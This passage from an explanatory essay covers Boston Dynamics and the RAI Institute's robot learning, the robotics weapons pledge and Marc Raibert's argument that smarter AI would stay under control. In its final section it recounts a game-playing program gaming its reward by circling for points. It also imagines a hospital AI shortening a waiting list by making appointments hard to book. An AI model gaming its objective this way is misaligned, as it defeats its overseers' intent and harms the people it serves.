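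The first policies did worse on the real robot than in simulation, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. The motors gave less torque than the simulator had predicted, the legs swung forward too slowly and the joints overshot. To compare the real and simulated robots, Miller and colleagues looked at the overall spread of joint angles, speeds and commands. They chose this over playing the same commands to both robots and comparing their paths, because small errors build up and the paths soon diverge for uninteresting reasons.

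One of their two measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average change that turns one set of values into the other. If three real knee speeds were 1, 2 and 3 radians a second and three simulated ones were 1, 3 and 5, the pairs would differ by 0, 1 and 2, and the distance would be the average, 1. An optimisation program then adjusted eight settings for joint friction and motor limits to bring the simulator closer to the robot, trying ten combinations in each of 100 rounds. The engineers needed only one pass of this before they trained a new policy in the corrected simulator and put it on Spot.

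Tripling Spot's speed is an achievement, but the comparison is with a controller for a commercial product, which has to be dependable around people and machinery. The result doesn't rule out that model predictive control could have made Spot run as fast. It also wasn't a record for Raibert's robots, since the tethered biped and WildCat had both run faster.

### Atlas, a bicycle and a stack of tyres

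Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute announced a partnership on Atlas in early 2025. The engineers recorded people's movements with motion capture, adapted them to the robot's proportions and trained a policy to reproduce them. According to the institute's review of its 2025 work, the training took about 150 million simulator runs, and the policy then worked on the real Atlas without any training on the robot itself.

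Learning from 150 million simulated runs is very different from the 109 tries behind the video of Atlas on the big steps. Raibert described those tries as robot learning too, with people helping. If each simulated run lasted ten seconds, the total would be about 48 years of practice. Simulated runs also leave no oil for a repair crew to clean up.

The Ultra Mobility Vehicle, a small self-balancing bicycle with a jumping mechanism on top, had no human movements to copy. So its engineers rewarded the policy for results, such as getting onto a table or holding a wheelie, and it had to find the movements. The engineers dropped the real wheels to measure their bounce and modelled how the battery's voltage behaved, so that the simulated bicycle would fail in realistic ways. The real bicycle learned to jump onto a one-metre table, do a front flip and hop on its rear wheel. The review gives no success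 rates for these stunts or for Atlas.

Within about a year, these results made Raibert's remark about the best performances out of date. His prediction that the two approaches would combine has held up better. In another of the institute's experiments, Spot used its legs and body as well as its arm to handle 15 kg car tyres, although the arm can lift at most 11 kg. A learned policy rolled the tyres. Sampling-based control, which tries many possible motions in a simulator and picks a good one, stood them up, dragged them and stacked them. Standing a tyre up took 5.9 seconds on average.

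AthenaZero, which the institute built for fast handling, is the closest thing yet to the hands that Raibert asked for. It can throw a baseball at 70 mph, and it can catch and bat at a distance of seven metres. Its control used optimised trajectories, adjusted during the movement, with no mention of reinforcement learning. Like the tyre-handling Spot, it depended on motion-capture cameras around the room, which measured the ball's position 240 times a second. A robot working in a home would not have those cameras.

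### What robots still don't understand

Nearly all of this progress is athletic. Spot can run and Atlas can copy a tumble, but neither understands what the movement is for. Will Knight observed in WIRED that people off camera supplied most of the intelligence behind the Boston Dynamics stunts. That is still true when a robot learns a movement from motion capture.

Boston Dynamics has worked with other organizations on the cognitive side. In August 2025, it and the Toyota Research Institute showed Atlas sorting and packing parts, controlled by a single model trained on demonstrations by people operating the robot remotely. In January 2026, the company announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to bring its Gemini Robotics models to Atlas. These models turn camera images and instructions in words into robot movements. The announcement was a plan for joint research, so it isn't evidence that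 Atlas can now understand a factory. But it suggests that Boston Dynamics expects methods from language models to carry over to robots better than Raibert's comment about pixels implied.

Remote control also avoids the hardest part of "Watch, Understand, Do", which is learning movements from a video of a mechanic. The mechanic's body differs from the robot's, and the video doesn't show how hard the fingers press. When a trainer steers the robot, as at Hyundai's centre in Georgia, the recording contains the robot's own joint movements and shows which of them worked.

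The institute's review of 2025 doesn't mention "Watch, Understand, Do". Under Raibert's rule, the project should have had a result to show every year, even if only to its own team. In the Vancouver talk, he still described learning from demonstration as a critical area for development. The review lists repair among the jobs that robots might one day do.

Repair is hard for robots, probably in part because it takes several steps and any of them can fail. The institute tested ReLIC, a method that lets Spot switch each limb between standing and handling things, on 12 tasks such as opening a drawer and putting something in it. Spot succeeded 78.9 percent of the time on average. If a repair took five steps in a row and each succeeded at that rate, independently of the others, the robot would complete about 31 percent of its repairs. It would also need to notice when a step had gone wrong.

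### The sale to SoftBank

Raibert told the InnoLead audience that the institute would have no revenue as long as he ran it, because he knew from experience how much attention products take. This left the institute dependent on its owner. By the end of 2025 it had more than 250 staff, and it published over 30 papers that year.

In November 2026 SoftBank completed its purchase of the institute from Hyundai for an undisclosed price, according to Le Fil Robotique's *SoftBank rachète le Robotics and AI Institute de Marc Raibert* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an article in The Robot Report. Several sources said that Hyundai's initial funding had run out, according to Le Fil Robotique's summary of an earlier article. This is plausible, since $400 million over four years is about $400,000 a year for each of 250 people, which isn't a lot for a laboratory that builds its own robots.

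SoftBank had sold its last Boston Dynamics shares to Hyundai only four months earlier. It also has stakes in several other robotics firms, including Skild AI, which develops general-purpose AI models for robots and could be a natural partner for the institute. Le Fil Robotique reports no plans for the two to work together and says it isn't known whether the institute will keep its independence or its research priorities. Hyundai is preparing to list Boston Dynamics on the stock market, as Nam reported in July. Boston Dynamics and the institute had shared an owner since 2022, but any further joint work on Atlas will now need approval from two separate owners.

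## The weapons pledge, fear of robots and smarter machines, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, two months after Hyundai and Boston Dynamics launched Raibert's institute, six robotics organizations promised in an open letter not to put weapons on their robots. Boston Dynamics signed the letter with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, a Chinese company whose four-legged robots compete with Spot.

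Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) includes the full text of the letter. The signatories pledged not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for them, and not to support anyone else in doing so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. The letter mentions people who had recently publicized their home-made attempts to arm commercial robots. According to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), the signatories had been discussing the problem for about a year.

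The letter argues that armed robots able to reach the places where people live and work would be dangerous and would damage public trust in robots. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that if people think a robot is going to harm them, that will hold back the industry.

Playter spoke for the company on the pledge, and Fridman credited him with leading the effort. Axios quoted Playter and not Raibert, although Raibert was still chairman in 2023. Any public comment from Raibert on the pledge is hard to find, so the company's position shouldn't be assumed to be his.

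Raibert's 2024 interview never mentions weapons or the pledge, which is surprising because the military comes up several times. Raibert said Boston Dynamics got a lot of DARPA funding and became very good at getting it. He recalled the trials at the Marine Corps base and credited a Marine named Ed Tovar with teaching him to answer "You can't do that" with "Why not?" Fridman didn't ask what Raibert thought a robot should never do.

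### What the pledge leaves open

The pledge allows unarmed work for armies and police forces. The signatories also say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand* welcomed the pledge but said it covers only one class of robot. The campaign, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, quoted James Vincent of The Verge, who noted that the robots could still do surveillance and reconnaissance alongside soldiers.

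Stop Killer Robots also raised concerns about Hyundai Rotem, a sister company of Boston Dynamics that was developing a legged defence robot to combine "unmanned weapon systems" with autonomous technology. Hyundai Rotem's press release described a different military robot, with both legs and wheels, as based on Spot. Boston Dynamics signed the pledge, but its parent company didn't. If Boston Dynamics helped put its designs or software into an armed Hyundai robot, it would break its promise not to support others. The press release doesn't show that this happened, because the robot it linked to Spot was not the one it described as armed.

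The letter names no inspector and sets no penalty, so nobody has the job of enforcing the pledge. Boston Dynamics does have a contract with each buyer, which at least gives it a claim against a buyer who breaks the terms. Playter said in his *Written Statement of Robert Playter* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum on AI risk, that the company's terms of sale had included these principles since it began selling robots.

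Technical safeguards have proved difficult. Playter told the senators that his company had experimented with ways for a robot to detect that someone had armed it, and called this a "complex, substantial undertaking". He didn't explain why, but one possible reason is that a camera and a gun can weigh the same, so a robot that senses the weight of a box on its back might not be able to distinguish them. An emergency stop button is also a problem, because a robot that shuts down on a staircase may fall on whoever is below. If anyone can press the button, a suspect could also use it to stop the robot during a police operation.

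Makers and users outside the pledge continued to arm robots. By December 2022, Michigan Tech (2022) had updated its note on the letter with a video of a Chinese company's robot dog that had a machine gun on its back and was dropped into place by a drone. A year later, Playter told the Senate forum that he had been surprised by a video of US Marines testing a Chinese-made robot dog armed with a rocket launcher.

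He wanted laws to fill part of this gap. Boston Dynamics was working with legislators in Massachusetts and other states on bills against making, selling or using a robot with a weapon mounted on it. The bills exempted the military and its contractors, as well as bomb squads that use robots to disable explosives. The company's own pledge is stricter because, as written, it stops Boston Dynamics from arming Spot for an army, which the bills would let another company do.

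### Military work in 2026

By late 2026 the US Air Force was using a robot dog to inspect aircraft at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia. Kovac (2026), in *Georgia air force base adopts robot dogs, drones to inspect airplanes*, calls the robot Spot. The contractor, Asylon Robotics, calls it DroneDog, so it is apparently a Boston Dynamics Spot with Asylon's equipment. It carries a high-resolution camera and works with a small drone to photograph the outside of each plane before and after repairs. The base had spent about $2.35 million on the first robot dog and drone, and expected to spend $10 million in total to add two more robot dogs and three drones.

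Agility, one of the signatories, is joining the same programme. On 3 December 2026, Agility and Asylon announced a multimillion-dollar contract to bring Digit, Agility's humanoid, to the depot. An Asylon executive told South (2026), in *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections*, that a full manual inspection of a C-5 Galaxy, a very large transport plane, can take four to six weeks, and that robots and software could cut that to days or hours.

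The robots take pictures and help with maintenance while technicians stay involved, and neither job is weaponization. The work does help an air force get its planes back into service sooner, but the pledge never ruled out working with the military.

China's army is considering more direct uses for humanoids. In August 2026, two days after humanoid robot games in Beijing, the army's official newspaper urged researchers to move humanoids from laboratories to military training grounds more quickly. It described them as "combatants", according to Walia's *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* (2026). The Star's *From dance floor to war* (2026) reports that military researchers have modelled humanoids in an urban assault force and behind enemy lines. UNN's *Китай готує людиноподібних роботів до бойових дій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same Reuters investigation, adds that there was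 no evidence yet that humanoids had been used in combat.

This makes Unitree the hardest signatory to judge. An army can buy a commercial robot and mount a weapon itself, so even a photograph of an armed Unitree robot wouldn't show whether the company had helped.

### Selfies with Spot

Raibert's comments on fear in the 2024 interview were about ordinary people meeting a robot. He said the media and YouTube commenters like to call his robots terrifying, but when he takes Spot to his talks, a crowd gathers to pose for selfies, drive the robot, pet it and put clothes on it. He added that the crowd might be "self-selecting".

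That caveat matters a lot because people who come to hear a roboticist are more likely than most to enjoy meeting a robot, and anyone who finds Spot frightening can stay at the back. Still, the crowds show that fear isn't universal and that it may fade at close range. Kovac, who tried the controls at the Georgia base, found the robot remarkably responsive and its gait "jaunty if still a touch creepy".

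The setting also matters. Someone could happily pet Spot at a lecture and still not want the police to send it down their street. In 2023 the Los Angeles City Council held two hearings on whether the police could accept a robot as a donation. Playter, whose company took part, told the Senate forum that the hearings were "very contentious" and lasted for hours, and that the council approved the donation with the minimum number of votes needed. He thought some opponents were using the robot to divert attention from the wider relationship between the police and the public. But that relationship is a good reason to care who operates a robot with cameras.

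Playter argued that the police robots save lives. In Florida, officers used a Spot to look into a car where a hostage-taker was holding a three-year-old, and they rescued the child unharmed. Boston Dynamics now requires its US police customers to write a policy on using the robot and share it with the community.

Fridman raised the issue of privacy at home, where a robot would be a camera that walks around. He thought people would come to accept it, as they have accepted phones. Raibert agreed, and noted that a phone has "two or three or four" cameras. Phones are a fair precedent for what people will accept, but their popularity doesn't show that the privacy worry is mistaken.

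On the 2023 podcast, Playter traced the fear of robots largely to fiction, going back to *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". He expanded on this in his Senate statement, submitted ten weeks before Raibert's interview. When people see a machine shaped like an animal or a person move surprisingly well, he wrote, they wrongly assume it also has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning abilities as broad as a person's. He wrote that Atlas could do a backflip but wouldn't be tying shoelaces for years or maybe decades.

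He also argued that robots can't take over suddenly, because companies have to manufacture them reliably and at a price people will pay. This argument is sound for robots but does little to answer fears about AI in general, as Playter seemed to recognise. He said on the podcast that people have learned to make machines safe through regulation and certification, but have no such experience with software that can spread around the world.

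TIME reported in 2023 that Raibert was assembling an ethics team, and that he acknowledged the threat to jobs but wasn't deterred by it. That September, The AI Institute (2023) announced that Kate Darling, a researcher from the MIT Media Lab with a background in law and economics, would lead the work. Her team would run experiments on how people respond to robots and how robots affect workplaces, to give policymakers data. Raibert said the aim was to "maximize the opportunities" of robotics and AI while minimizing the risks.

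Darling shares the engineers' impatience with killer-robot stories. In a lecture at Duke University, she complained that popular culture always repeats the same one. According to the university's Sanford School of Public Policy, she thinks it distracts from what matters about the technology. The institute said her team would focus on how people and robots will live and work together. Whether people could lose control of a much more capable AI is a separate question, and Raibert had already told TIME he didn't believe they could.

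### Raibert's argument about smarter machines

Near the end of the 2024 interview, Fridman asked whether AI would ever reach or exceed human intelligence. Raibert said that intelligence is many different things, and that computers were already ahead of people at some of them and not even close at others, so a proper answer would need a detailed list. He said the public conversation about AGI puzzled him, then asked Fridman whether he thought anyone in the world was smarter than himself. Fridman said yes, and when Raibert asked whether he found that threatening, he said no.

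With the remarks that followed, the argument goes like this:

1. Some people are smarter than you, and you don't find them threatening.
2. So greater intelligence isn't a threat in itself.
3. Computers could easily be smarter than people and still be "under our control", as computers generally are.
4. Every technology has risks as well as benefits. Cars pollute and kill about 1.25 million people a year, yet they are a boon, and engineers can make them safer.
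5. So there is no reason to assume that smarter computers are a threat.

Fridman objected after the third step. He said people fear systems that are 10 or 100 times smarter than humans and follow different moral codes. Such a system might cause great harm while doing what its programmers asked, and people might not be able to stop it, or even see the harm until it was too late.

Raibert replied that this reminded him of the film *Oppenheimer*, in which the scientists consider whether their first nuclear explosion might set the whole world on fire. "I guess it's possible," he said, but he didn't think it was worth worrying about, and he moved on to cars.

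The first two steps contain an important truth, that being clever doesn't give a person or a machine any wish to do harm. People who expect AI to turn on its makers simply because it has become intelligent are taking the idea from the films Playter complained about.

But intelligence doesn't supply good aims either, and it makes a swindler more dangerous. Most people can live safely among others who are smarter because the gap is small, everyone needs much the same things, and plenty of other smart people enforce the laws. None of these conditions would automatically hold for a machine. Fridman's objection also applies to machines that aren't hostile. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list. The system could do what the hospital asked by making appointments so hard to book that patients give up.

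The argument depends mostly on the third step. Raibert asked why anyone should *assume* that smarter computers are a threat. That they could be under control is enough to challenge the assumption, but to say that the danger isn't worth worrying about, he needs control to be likely. He and Fridman disagree about whether it is, so he can't take it for granted.

His evidence is that people control computers now. He had told TIME much the same about robots, saying that they "do what you tell them to do." He meant this as a complaint, because robots usually need a well-defined environment to do it in, and his institute was trying to build robots that could understand a situation nobody had explained. Such robots would need fewer instructions and make more of their own decisions. The institute's jumping bicycle, which worked out its own movements, is a small example. Its engineers can still switch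 it off, but people's control over machines that follow detailed instructions is weaker evidence about machines that choose their own methods.

Even simple software can surprise the people who train it. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program drove the boat in circles, hitting the same targets again and again, because that scored more than finishing the race.

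A boat in a video game is far from the catastrophe Fridman described, and researchers can change the reward and train the program again. Still, cases like this are evidence against assuming that computers are controllable by default.

### Cars and the atmosphere

Raibert's figure for road deaths was about right, as the World Health Organization estimated 1.19 million for 2021. The comparison with cars is also reasonable, because a technology's harms have to be weighed against its benefits before they count as a case against it. If AI helped to cure diseases, people would die because of a delay too.

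Cars became safer because each crash did limited damage, so engineers could study the wreck, add a seat belt or a better brake, and sell a safer car the next year. Raibert has worked the same way during his career, and Boston Dynamics had a motto for it, "build it, break it, fix it". The method depends on surviving the failures, but Fridman was describing one that people might notice too late to repair, and the history of the car offers little guidance on that. Playter's remark about certification points to another difference, which is that faulty software can be everywhere within hours, much faster than a faulty car design that reaches the roads one vehicle at a time.

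Raibert's comparison in TIME has a similar weakness. He said nobody would refuse to teach a one-year-old because of the horrible things the child might one day do. That is a good argument against stopping AI research altogether. But parents supervise small children closely. They also expect them to grow up and leave their control, so the comparison is odd coming from Raibert, who expects to keep machines under control.

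The *Oppenheimer* example supports Fridman's point better than Raibert's. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did worry about setting the atmosphere on fire, and they calculated whether it could happen. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942. The heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would make more of them fuse. The reaction could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. Hans Bethe and others concluded that the gas would lose energy faster, and a 1946 Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller explained why.

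So the scientists could stop worrying because someone had taken the danger seriously enough to check it. Raibert can fairly say that a frightening idea turned out to be wrong, and that nobody can halt a project for every disaster someone imagines. But the physicists had equations for nuclear reactions and radiation, and nobody has a comparable calculation for an AI much more capable than people.

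Without an estimate of how likely the danger is, weighing risks against benefits depends heavily on a guess. If a technology had a one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives, or more than six years of road deaths at Raibert's figure. At one in a million, it would be 8,000 lives, or two to three days of road deaths. Raibert called the danger possible but never said how likely he thought it was, and Fridman didn't ask.
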